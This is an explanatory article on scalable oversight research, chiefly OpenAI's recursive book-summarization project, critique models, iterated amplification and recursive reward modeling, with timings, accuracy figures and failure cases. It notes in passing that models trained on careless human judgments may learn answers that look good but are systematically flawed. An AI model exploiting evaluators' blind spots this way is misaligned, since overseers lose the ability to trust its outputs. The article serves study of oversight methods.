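# Recursive decomposition and model-written critiques as aids to human evaluators

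## Why is it costly for people to check AI output, and what were these tools meant to change?

Recursive decomposition and model-written critiques are two ways of using AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems. Recursive decomposition splits a large task into parts, and those parts into smaller ones, until a person can do or judge each piece. A model-written critique points out a flaw in an answer. OpenAI tried these ideas in three projects: a system that summarizes whole books (2021), models that criticize summaries (2022) and CriticGPT, which criticizes code (2024). Developers train language models partly on human judgments, but good judgments of long or technical output are slow and expensive to collect. All three projects addressed this bottleneck. Here, an evaluator is anyone who judges a model's output, and a labeler is an evaluator whom the developer pays to write,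 compare or rate outputs for training or testing.

### From a judgment to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word of internet text, which is different from learning to do what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to teach it the latter. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used RLHF to train a model to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is tomorrow. The two of them will cycle to the beach, it won't be warm enough to swim, and he doesn't know what to bring.

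Training begins with demonstrations, which are example answers that a person writes for the model to imitate. Here the demonstrations were the posters' own short summaries, while in other projects labelers write them. Researchers call this imitation behavioral cloning. A known weakness is that it doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so training may penalize an invented fact no more than an odd choice of word.

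So the next step asks people to choose rather than write. A labeler reads the post and two candidate summaries. One includes the girl he met a few days ago, the other includes the cycling and the nerves, and the labeler picks the better of the two. That choice is a comparison. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict such choices. It gives each summary a score *r*, and the scores translate into a probability:

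P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean even odds. If A leads by one point, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step, the summarizer writes summaries of new posts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the summarizer to produce summaries that score higher. A penalty keeps it close to the version that learned by imitation, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike anything it has seen. The method saves human labor because no labeler takes part at this stage. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, and the resulting reward model could score as many summaries as they liked. People preferred summaries from a small model trained this way to the posters' own 61% of the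 time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

Labelers spend much of their time reading the material they judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated that labelers took 2.5 minutes to read a passage of roughly 600 tokens, another 4 to write a demonstration, and 1.5 to compare two summaries. Developers therefore try to get several judgments from one reading. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labelers rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. Their team of about 40 contractors covered some 33,000 prompts. The project also spent time on screening tests, detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. Even so, two labelers agreed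 with each other only about 73% of the time, and the project collected only one opinion for most comparisons.

### Two ways for judging to fail

A Reddit post takes a minute or two to read, but Wu and colleagues' labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a novel and over an hour more to write a summary of it. If each of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts had required that much reading, the reading alone would have taken almost 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work. A patient person can tell a good summary of a novel from a bad one, but nobody can afford to hire enough people to do this at that scale.

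The other failure is that the evaluator finishes in good time but reaches the wrong verdict. Suppose a labeler compares two short programs that compute the average delivery time of a shop's orders. The first is tidy and well commented but crashes on any day without orders, while the second is clumsy but correct. The labeler doesn't think of days without orders and prefers the tidy program. The reward model is trained on the labeler's choice, not on whether the programs are correct, so it learns to give tidy code with that crash the higher score. The next round of training then pushes the programmer model toward writing such code. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warned that if evaluators check carelessly, a model may learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed.

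More time helps only if the evaluator has the knowledge to use it. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* puts the difficulty in terms of ground truth. Where a person can read a transcript and see whether something went wrong, developers can fix the fault and try again; where the problems are too subtle to catch, they have nothing reliable to correct against. Milder versions turn up even in short texts. Stiennon and colleagues recount that in earlier work of the same kind, labelers had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. They answered with closer training and regular feedback, and in their own project labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons. (The researchers agreed with one another on 73%.)

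Wu and colleagues chose not to save evaluators' effort by replacing their judgments with an easily computed measure, such as how many words a summary shares with a reference text. Such measures track what people want less closely, and a model trained hard to maximize them can behave in ways nobody intended.

The general problem is called scalable oversight, and the term's definition has shifted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who used it to mean making effective use of limited human oversight in training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The novel fits the older definition, which concerns the amount of oversight available,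 while the crash on the empty day is a small, present-day instance of the gap in competence that the newer one describes.

### Why the price of a judgment mattered

Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Many of the researchers behind these tools hoped to achieve it by supplying better feedback in the same kind of training that developers already use to make models capable. But if careful supervision makes a model far more expensive, developers have a reason to supervise less carefully.

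*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set a design requirement that training aligned agents should carry no disadvantage in cost or performance, so as to remove the incentive to create unaligned ones. Others call the extra cost an alignment tax. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term credits Paul Christiano, an author of several of the papers discussed here, with distinguishing two responses, getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it. Tools that make human judgment cheaper are an example of the second.

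Ouyang and colleagues wrote that an alignment technique with a high "tax" might not be adopted. They chiefly meant the other abilities a model loses during alignment training, but the cost of human labor could also discourage adoption. For InstructGPT, computing and labeling costs were still low. The largest model's final training run used under 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3, the model it started from, and labeling was affordable because the prompts were mostly for tasks that a contractor could judge. Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that having people supervise models on every task would be prohibitively expensive. It was unclear how much human checking would cost once the outputs were books or large programs.

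### The proposals of 2018

Two papers published within weeks of each other gave similar answers: let the models do part of the checking.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a question too large to answer alone into subquestions, gives each to a copy of the model being trained, and combines the replies into an answer. The model is then trained to give that answer directly. At first its replies are random, so the person can answer only questions she could answer without help, and the model learns to answer those. With its help she can then answer slightly harder questions, the model learns these too, and the person and model together stay a little ahead of the model alone. One of the paper's examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Copies of the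 model estimate costs, forecast use and look for risks, while the person decides how to weigh these considerations. The method requires only that a person coordinating several copies do at least somewhat better than a single copy. To reduce the person's work, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, then generates the training data in her place.

Leike and colleagues' version, recursive reward modeling, keeps the user as the judge. The user first trains an agent on a task simple enough to evaluate unaided, with a reward model as in RLHF. That agent then helps the user evaluate the next agent, which works on a harder task, and so on. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, follow the characters' development and assess the flow of the prose,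 and the user judges the novel using these reports. Each report is easier to produce than the novel, and the user can train the assistants by the same method. One risk is that the list of things to check is incomplete, since the novelist agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. Another is that errors accumulate, if a slightly faulty assistant leads the user to train a worse successor. Leike and colleagues left open whether training could reduce such errors.

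The evidence at this point was thin. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program in place of a person. The program had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per problem, whereas training on the correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification therefore needed far less expert input, but, as they wrote, the experiments did not show whether people can break up interesting real tasks. Leike and colleagues proposed a research agenda and said that its success was not guaranteed.

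Both proposals depend on the assumption that judging the help is easier than judging the task itself, which Saunders and colleagues later spelled out. So does a third proposal, debate, in which AI systems argue for competing answers before a human judge. In Saunders and colleagues' example, finding a bug in a program may mean reading hundreds of lines with no idea where to look. Once a critic has reported that the program divides by the number of orders, which can be zero, the evaluator needs to check only one line and one case. Leike and colleagues had relied on a related claim, that judging a result is often easier than producing it, and supported it with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

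The assumption does not always hold. Leike and colleagues noted that a bare yes or no can be as hard to check as to work out, but they thought that asking for an explanation as well would usually make checking easier than working out the answer. With bug reports, confirming a real bug is easy, but a program may still have bugs when a critic reports none, and an evaluator may need a long time to establish that a plausible report is false.

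OpenAI's three tools apply the assumption to real text and code. The book summarizer lets labelers judge summaries of short passages, and then summaries of those summaries, without reading the rest of the book. The 2022 critique models and CriticGPT give the evaluator a list of possible flaws to confirm or dismiss.

### Four outcomes to keep apart

"Helping evaluators" can mean at least four things. A tool may reduce the time each judgment takes, increase the number of flaws evaluators find, raise verdict accuracy (how often an evaluator's final judgment matches a known right answer), or improve the model that developers later train on those judgments. A tool that does one of these may not do the others, as an invented case shows.

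A labeler checks 20 short programs, of which 10 are correct and 10 contain one bug each, and rejects any program in which she believes she has found a bug. She checks this batch alone and a similar batch with a critic that reports possible bugs. Some of the critic's reports are wrong but convincing.

| | Alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per program | 6 | 4 |
| Bugs found, out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
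| Correct programs rejected, out of 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Right verdicts, out of 20 | 14 | 14 |

With the critic, she works a third faster and finds three more bugs, but her verdicts are exactly as accurate as before because she also believes three more false alarms. Counting only bugs would make the critic look very successful, while measuring only the accuracy of her verdicts would show no effect and miss the hours saved.

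The table doesn't show how good a model trained on her verdicts would be. With the critic, her most common error changed from accepting faulty programs to rejecting good ones. If the four good programs she rejected are all short and lack redundant safety checks, the reward model will learn to give concise code lower scores, and the programmer model will start to pad its code. If the four have nothing in common, the errors may largely cancel out over many thousands of judgments, and the extra bugs she caught could make the new model better. Finding out which happens would require training the model and testing it.

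## How can people train a book summarizer without reading the books?

In the 2021 project, labelers trained a model to summarize novels while reading a page or two at a time. The model learned to condense passages of that length, and a program applied it repeatedly until one summary covered the whole book.

### Splitting the task

Wu and colleagues started from a general procedure similar to iterated amplification. Given a task, a model can either *decompose* it, by first asking for the answer to a simpler task, or *respond*, by answering with the help of any answers to simpler tasks it already has.

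```
do(task, answers):
    if the task still needs a simpler one:
        subtask = decompose(task, answers)
        answer  = do(subtask, no answers yet)
        return do(task, answers + answer)
    else:
        return respond(task, answers)
```

The paper's example is a research report on climate change interventions. The model might first produce the subtask of listing the most promising interventions, which might in turn require finding out how effective it is to reduce food waste. The model produces subtasks one at a time so that a later one can depend on an earlier answer. Tasks that need no further splitting are called leaf tasks.

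A model could in principle learn both operations. For books, Wu and colleagues had it learn only the second, and a fixed program did all the splitting:

```
summarize(text, depth):
    if text is short:
        source = text
    else:
        source = ""
        for each piece of text, in order:
            source += summarize(piece, depth + 1)
    summary = model(source, earlier summaries at this depth)
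    save summary under this depth
    return summary
```

The program cuts the text at chapter breaks and blank lines where it can, with some randomness, so the same book can produce different trees. Only the call to `model` involves learning. Every call has the same form (earlier summaries, then the text, then "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for a summary), so one model can handle every level. The researchers first tried separate models for the leaf tasks and the level above, but a single model worked better.

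A fixed program is simple, but it splits the book without regard to content. For example, it can't add a question about who a new character is when she appears. Wu and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to split hard real-world tasks itself.

There is now some evidence that models can choose how to split a task themselves. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, stored a long input in a programming environment and let the model write code to search it, cut it up and call a model on the pieces. On a test whose answers depend on nearly every line of a 131,000-token input, GPT-5 scored 44 unaided and 56 with this method. It scored only 36 when it could write code but couldn't call a model on the pieces, so the recursion mattered there. Recursion mattered much less on questions about a collection of 1,000 documents, where GPT-5 scored 91 with it and 88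 without. These tests have known answers, so nobody had to judge the intermediate steps, and the results don't show whether a labeler could supervise a model that splits each task in its own way.

### One book, level by level

The training books averaged over 100,000 words. The program cut an average book into about 200 passages, and the tree above them looked roughly like this. (The counts in the last two rows follow from the limit of eight summaries per task.)

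| Level | Tasks | What the model receives | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf tasks | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| First composition level | about 20 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens |
| Second composition level | about 3 | up to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens |
| Final summary | 1 | about 3 summaries | 384 tokens |

A composition task is any task above the leaves, where the input consists of summaries. The 200 passages total about 120,000 tokens. Their summaries total at most 25,600 tokens, the summaries at the next level total at most 3,840, and the final summary is at most 384. Wu and colleagues aimed to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten at each level, though usually by less at the top. Very long books occasionally needed another level.

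OpenAI's online demonstration included a smaller tree, for *Romeo and Juliet*. According to *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, an item in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the play's 25,433 words became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then 7 summaries totaling 692 words, then a single summary of 116 words.

Because the intermediate summaries are kept, a reader who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it down the tree to the passage it came from. The procedure also has no upper limit on book length, since a longer book only adds more summaries to the tree.

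### Why the model also sees earlier summaries

If passage 150 of a novel opens with "She refused him again," a model that receives only that passage can't identify either character. The program therefore gives each leaf or composition task the summaries that come just before it at the same depth, meaning the same number of steps below the final summary. These summaries also help the new one follow on from the last, since the program will later join the two.

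GPT-3's context window (the text a model can take in at once, including what it writes) was only 2,048 tokens. A 600-token passage and its 128-token summary leave room for about ten full-length earlier summaries, and the program drops the oldest first. The input for passage 150 would therefore include summaries of roughly passages 140 to 149 and nothing from the opening chapters. A composition task that joins thirteen full-length summaries has room for at most one earlier summary. Wu and colleagues also tried supplying the earlier text itself, but this worked less well because so little of it fitted.

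Another way to carry the story forward is to keep one running summary and update it with each new passage. *BooookScore* (2023), a study of book-length summarization, found that merging summaries in a tree gave more coherent results than keeping a running summary, but the running summary could preserve more detail.

### A round of training

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The best model available at the time fills in the lower summaries. Labelers could have written these, but Wu and colleagues judged that prohibitively expensive.
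2. The program picks one task, or node, from the tree.
3. A labeler writes a summary for that node, or compares summaries that the model in training has written for it.
4. The researchers train GPT-3 on the new data together with all the data from earlier rounds, using behavioral cloning for the demonstrations and RLHF for the comparisons.

The improved model can fill in the lower summaries for the next round.

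Labelers judged summaries on coverage of the important information, accuracy and coherence. For composition tasks especially, they also considered whether a summary described larger developments or merely listed events. They were asked to treat length as a budget, because if they simply preferred longer summaries, the model would learn to fill all the space allowed. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, for example, the labeler had to decide which made better use of its length.

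The researchers began each run of reinforcement learning from the latest model trained by imitation, even when they had a better one from an earlier run. Continuing from the earlier run tended to make the writing less varied. At one point the model had a strong tendency to begin summaries by saying that some character "reflects".

In reinforcement learning, an episode is the stretch of behavior over which rewards add up. Wu and colleagues made each node its own episode, so the reward model scores the summary of passage 57 only as a summary of that passage, and nothing further up the tree changes the score. If this summary leaves out a locked door that the solution to the murder later depends on, the final summary will suffer, but the training signal for passage 57 won't reflect that.

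Separate episodes match how labelers worked, judging one node at a time. Longer episodes, covering more of the tree, would give the model more practice on the kind of input it receives in use. But the same amount of computing would then cover fewer trees, and the reward model would have to score text less like its training data. Wu and colleagues left the choice between long and short episodes open.

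### Leaves first

Early in the project, the model wrote poor leaf summaries. Comparing two summaries that are each based on the same dozen muddled ones wastes a labeler's time and produces noisy data. Wu and colleagues found that labelers agreed with one another less often when they rated the input summaries as less coherent. Training therefore began at the bottom of the tree and at the start of each book.

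In the first stage, the researchers used only the "first leaves", the 10 to 13 opening passages that feed the first composition task. When those summaries looked reasonable, they added that composition task, which completes the first subtree. In the last stage, they drew tasks from the full tree. They had no fixed criterion for moving between stages and did so when the models seemed good enough. Before the last stage, the model could already summarize whole books, although it had trained only on tasks from the openings of books.

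For the full tree, the program first picked a depth at random and then a task at that depth. Leaves make up about nine tenths of an average tree but were only about a third of the tasks chosen this way in reinforcement learning. The researchers later listed this imbalance as one possible reason for the last stage's disappointing results.

In any such tree, each new model changes the inputs to the levels above, even when training starts with the leaves. Suppose the current model writes leaf summaries as flat lists of events. Labelers write and compare composition summaries based on those lists, and the next model learns from their work. That model also writes better leaf summaries, which are denser and name fewer minor characters. When it summarizes a whole book, its composition tasks contain a kind of text that wasn't in its training data. Training on the new inputs will change the leaf summaries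 again, because the same model writes summaries at both levels.

Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, because the model's own output causes the mismatch between the inputs in training and the inputs in use. It gets worse higher in the tree and later in the book, where more of the input is the model's own writing. They didn't measure its size systematically. But labelers generally rated summaries one level up more highly after the model had further training on leaf tasks, so at that level, at least, the benefit of better inputs seems to have outweighed their unfamiliarity.

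### What labelers checked the summaries against

The method depends on labelers judging each summary only against the text that the model received. That text is a passage of the book for a leaf task and a set of summaries for a composition task, where the labeler doesn't look at the chapters those summaries cover.

The rule keeps every judgment small. Even to judge the final summary, a labeler needs to read only about three short texts. But the rule also means that if a lower summary contains an error, everyone working on the summaries above it takes the error as fact. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

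One level up, the labeler has a dozen summaries in front of her, and one of them wrongly reports a marriage proposal instead of a dance. If she compares a new summary that repeats the proposal with one that mentions the dance, the rule requires her to mark the second as inaccurate, because the dance isn't in the summaries she was given. The reward model then learns to prefer the false statement, even though she followed the rule. If another of the dozen summaries does mention the dance, she may notice the contradiction, but she can't look up which version is right.

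OpenAI's 2021 announcement of the project, *Summarizing books with human feedback*, described the model's chapter summaries as help for people who evaluate summaries of books. In recursive reward modeling, evaluators would use the chapter summaries this way while still judging the final summary against the book. The project's labelers instead followed a rule that made the lower summaries the standard. The score at the top of the tree therefore measures how well the final summary condenses the few below it, and it measures how well that summary covers the book only if the lower summaries are sound.

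The labelers sometimes had more information than the model. In the first stage, they usually worked through a book's opening passages in one sitting to save time, so they had read the earlier passages in full, while the model had only summaries of them. The researchers later considered this a mistake, partly because it complicated their software.

Wu and colleagues describe an alternative in an appendix. The labeler at each node would judge a summary of the whole section of the book beneath it, using the lower summaries as aids and opening the original text whenever she needed to. The reward at the top would then correspond to the real goal, a good summary of the book, and labelers could settle contradictions by checking the source. The researchers thought this approach would be especially attractive if the model could also answer questions about the text.

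They found the idea appealing but started with the simpler version because their models had too little context to consult the original, the software would have become more complicated, and the labelers' task would have become somewhat harder. Even with more context, a labeler who consults the book only when something looks wrong would probably miss plausible errors, such as a marriage proposal wrongly reported in a summary of a Jane Austen novel.

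The first of the three reasons no longer applies to books of ordinary length. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which 922,000 can be input, enough for more than seven average books from the 2021 training set. Labelers still take as long to read a book as they did in 2021.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested something close to the alternative, but using only models. Llama 3.1 models summarized 151 long legal documents and 194 recent books by merging summaries in a tree. In some versions, the models also received source passages when merging, either alongside the lower-level summaries or in place of them. Versions with source passages almost always scored best on five automatic measures. The version that most often scored best used key sentences selected from the source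 alongside the summaries, the arrangement closest to the one in the appendix.

The gain varied. On the two measures that check a summary directly against its source, the smaller model did about as well with plain merging as with passages alongside the summaries, and improved clearly only when passages replaced the summaries. No labelers took part, so the experiment is evidence about how faithfully models write when they can see the source. A separate test would be needed to find out how much better labelers would judge with the book at hand, and how much of the saved time they would spend looking things up.

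## How much labeling time did decomposition save, and what did it cost in quality?

Wu and colleagues estimated that each data point would have taken over 50 times as much labeler time if labelers had had to read whole books. Readers of the full books occasionally rated the model's summaries as highly as human-written ones, but rated them much lower on average.

### What "over 50 times" compares

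The estimate compares two timings. Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it, so one summary took at least 780 minutes. Summarizing a single node of the tree generally took 10 to 15 minutes, including the reading. The 780-minute figure is 52 to 78 times as long.

Leaf tasks were even quicker. A demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison took 4, including 2.5 minutes of reading for each. To save reading time, labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage, two at a time. Spreading one reading over three comparisons should have cut each to 2.3 minutes, but in practice each took 1.8, making comparisons over three times as fast as demonstrations. Part of the extra speed may come from overlap between the judgments, because a labeler who prefers A to B and B to C has little left to decide about A and C.

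Wu and colleagues tested whether the faster comparisons trained a model as well as demonstrations did, using the opening passages of books and a model with 6 billion parameters (their largest had 175 billion). Training on 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations. At the timings above, the mixed set takes about 690 hours to collect and the demonstrations about 1,080. When they doubled both sets, the model trained on the mixed set was clearly better, and its data still took over a third less time to collect.

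That experiment measured quality as well as time. Wu and colleagues have no quality comparison to go with their 50-fold figure, because they estimated the labeling time for training on whole books without trying it.

### Labeling a whole tree takes longer than reading the book

The average tree has about 224 tasks, of which 200 are leaves. The table applies the 2021 timings to several ways of using a labeler's time on one book.

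| Job | Labeler hours |
|---|---|
| Write a summary for one node | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Read the book and write one summary | 13 |
| Read the book once and write ten summaries | 22 |
| Write a summary for every node in the tree | 37 to 56 |

The last row uses the general figure of 10 to 15 minutes per node. With the faster timing for leaves, the total drops to about 27 hours, still twice as long as reading the book and summarizing it. Reading the 200 passages alone would take over 8 hours. Splitting a book into pieces therefore saves no labor by itself.

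Decomposition saved time because labelers labeled only a sample of the nodes and the model filled in the rest. Wu and colleagues calculated that labelers could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books in the time it took to collect 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons. If every node had needed a label, 100,000 labels would have covered only about 450 books.

Sampling works if what the model learns on some nodes carries over to the others, and the evidence that it does is encouraging. Models trained only on tasks from the first subtree, which makes up about a twentieth of an average tree, summarized whole books about as well as models trained on tasks from the whole tree. Wu and colleagues found the full-tree models disappointing, but the result also means that labelers didn't need to work on the later parts of a book.

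The ratio also depends on how many summaries or comparisons a labeler produces from each reading. In the third row of the table, each summary takes 2.2 hours, which is 9 to 13 times as long as a node. Wu and colleagues said that sharing the reading across summaries could save a lot of time, but that labelers found it hard to write several distinct summaries of one book. Sharing it across comparisons would be easier. If a labeler read a novel and then made 30 five-minute comparisons between model-written summaries of it, each comparison would take 29 minutes including its share of the reading time, against three to five minutes in the tree. The ratio would fall to between six and nine, although 30 comparisons about one novel would probably be less useful for training a model than 30 about different novels.

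The data points also differ in kind. A comparison between two summaries of a novel is evidence about what makes a good summary of a novel, while a comparison at a leaf is evidence about condensing a page or two. This difference mattered less in 2021 because GPT-3 couldn't take a whole book as input. Wu and colleagues thought that training on whole books with straightforward methods would probably have been infeasible, whatever the labeling budget.

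### What people who had read the books thought

Labelers working within the decomposition tree never checked the final summary against the book, so only people who had read the book could test how well the summary represented it.

Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. They needed recent books because GPT-3 had learned a lot about older ones in training. On a public set of questions about stories, GPT-3 did extremely well without being given the text or a summary. When the researchers changed many of the names in a Harry Potter book, their summarizer still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

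Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. The 80 readings took over 12 hours each, or more than 960 hours in total, and writing the summaries took about 80 hours more. In that time, labelers could have completed 4,000 to 6,000 tasks from the decomposition tree.

The best model's summaries scored far below human-written ones on average, but over 5% scored 6, which OpenAI described as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% scored 5. Among the largest models, those trained with RLHF did significantly better than those trained only by imitation. The labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model-written summary was better, so the ratings reflect more than personal taste.

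One of the books, Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, follows a girl called Finn who dies in a car crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In a model summary that readers rated 2 out of 7, the crash kills her best friend Mo, who in the novel survives and investigates what happened. The summary also misidentifies Finn's brother Oz as the brother of her sister's boyfriend. Labelers reported confusion between characters more than any other problem. The next most common problem was missing the point of the book, as in a summary of Barack Obama's memoir that omitted his presidency. The model also tended to list events without connecting them, and it handled flashbacks badly. Nonfiction was easier, and the six nonfiction books among the 40 all ranked in the top eleven.

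Readers rated whole-book summaries significantly lower than labelers had rated summaries at any single level of the tree, so the researchers would have overestimated their summaries if they had relied only on the quicker ratings of individual nodes. The quicker ratings did help them choose between models, though only a few cases show this. Even before the test on whole books, node ratings had made clear that the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The settings for randomness in the model's writing that worked best on leaf tasks also worked best on whole books.

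Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement reported how much accuracy evaluators lose by not reading the book. The researchers could have measured this by asking people who had seen only the chapter summaries to rank summaries of the whole book, then comparing their rankings with those of people who had read the book.

### How acceptable parts add up to a poor whole

In an average tree, a fact from the book passes through four rounds of summarizing. If each round reported it correctly 90% of the time, it would reach the final summary intact 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 80% per round, that would fall to 41%. A labeler who judges one round at a time sees only the errors from that round. Wu and colleagues attributed the much lower whole-book ratings to this accumulation of errors.

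Better summarizing at each step would reduce these losses. Other errors come from splitting the text, such as the mistaken marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*. Similarly, even a good summary of one passage in a mystery may leave out the locked door.

Decomposition can drop a theme from the final summary even when labelers judge every summary correctly. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which small details, scattered over many chapters, show that love or resentment is building. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the composition tasks receive none of them, and the final summary misses a main theme of the book.

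Training on the upper levels didn't help, even though that is where the model learns to pull a story together. The researchers could only guess why. They had done little tuning of the largest models because it took so much computing, and incoherent input summaries had made labelers' comparisons at the upper levels noisier. The best full-tree model had improved at composition tasks but become worse at leaves, leaving it about even overall. A later one was worse at every level. None of these explanations fits that result well, and Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck in training.

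### Judging an argument one step at a time

Wu and colleagues called it an open question how far natural tasks can be decomposed, and cited an experiment that tested this with people only. The research group Ought asked in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) whether people who each see one small step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true.

The texts were movie reviews by Roger Ebert, each about a page long. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotes that supported each one. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step, either the claim with its subclaims or a subclaim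 with its quotes, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought analyzed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the two-level arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones, so it was right about 34 of the 49, or 69%. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

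That result is fragile. Judges gave widely different estimates for the same step, so the outcome depended on how Ought combined them and what threshold it set for passing. It chose both after seeing the data, aiming to reject false claims. Two other settings it reported gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Simpler arguments, with quotes directly under the claim, reached 65%, and Ought couldn't tell whether the second level had helped. Ought's staff also wrote the claims, under instructions to choose ones that suited a two-level argument.

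The individual mistakes are more informative. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats" as an insult to people in their twenties. Details scattered through the review made their age clear, but no short quote did. Human readers made the same error here that the model made with *Pride and Prejudice*. The procedure also seems to have rejected some true claims because the evidence for them was indirect. In one review, a whole paragraph gave a favorable impression of the film, but no single sentence in it revealed much about the film's quality, so a short quote could capture little of that impression.

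Judges also struggled to notice missing evidence. For one claim, the subclaims showed that a reviewer was glad a banned film was spreading, but not that he was glad about its political message. Judges overlooked the gap, and the second expert could not point it out because rebuttals had to be quotes. In the book project, labelers had no opponent to tell them what a set of summaries had left out.

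### Asking better questions, or going back to the text

A model could learn to split books better than a fixed program does, for example by adding its own questions. Wu and colleagues thought this might solve some of the problems, though perhaps not the problem of themes spread thinly through a book.

In a small experiment in their appendix, the summaries answered more questions when the model was given each question in advance. They first ran the summarizer over stories from the public question set without the questions, and judged 10 of 100 questions correctly answerable from the final summaries. When they gave the model the question at every node, with instructions to answer it or else summarize whatever was relevant, 29 were answerable. The pieces were the same, but the model could now pick out what was relevant to the question in each one. The drawback is that each question requires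 another run through the whole book, and somebody has to know what to ask. For example, the first summary of a mystery may leave out a locked door that a reader would only think to ask about after finishing the book.

Ought proposed larger arguments made of simpler steps, and rebuttals that could explain what was wrong in words. It hadn't tried either.

The other reply is to let evaluators open the source. An evaluator who thought to check the chapter would catch the false marriage proposal. Access helps less with a theme that builds over 30 chapters. Any one passage contains only a minor detail, so to judge whether the details add up to a theme, she has to read much of the book, which uses up the time that decomposition saved.

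### Models that take in the whole book

Many current models can read a whole novel at once, which removes the original reason for splitting it. They still weight its parts differently than human summarizers do.

Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had nine models summarize 150 public-domain novels, sometimes with the full text and sometimes from the title and author alone. Another model matched each sentence of these summaries, and of the novels' plot summaries on Wikipedia, to the chapters it described. With the full text, the models skipped 27% of chapters on average, compared with 22% for Wikipedia's editors. From the title and author alone, they skipped 42%. GPT 5.4 skipped 17% on average across all the prompts.

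The models leaned toward the end of the book when they had the text. On a scale from 0 for the first chapter to 1 for the last, the average position described was 0.54 for Wikipedia sentences, 0.57 for model sentences written with the text, and 0.53 for those written without it. The shift is small on average, but for some models, including GPT 5.4, much of it comes from a spike in the last few chapters. The 2021 summarizer leaned toward earlier material. Hicke and colleagues also examined the internals of one small model on four novels to see which chapter it weighted most heavily as it wrote each sentence. The sentence described that chapter around 90% of the time for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, and about 30% of the time for *Rookwood*, which has 51.

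Wikipedia's editors aren't an ideal standard, and the matching was imperfect. More importantly, the study measured which chapters a summary covers, not whether what it says about them is true.

### What it costs to check a summary against a book

Checking a summary for false statements brings back the original problem, because the checker has to know the book. *BooookScore* avoided this in 2023 by assessing only whether summaries made sense. The study had GPT-4, with no extra training, summarize 100 recent books using the 2021 merging method and the running-summary alternative. Annotators read the summaries without the books and marked whatever confused them. Each summary took half an hour to annotate and cost $15, for a total of 100 hours and $3,000. Annotators could catch a confusing claim, such as a man's brother marrying a woman who seems to be their mother, but would have missed a fluent,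 consistent falsehood. The researchers did not assess accuracy because the books were too long to check.

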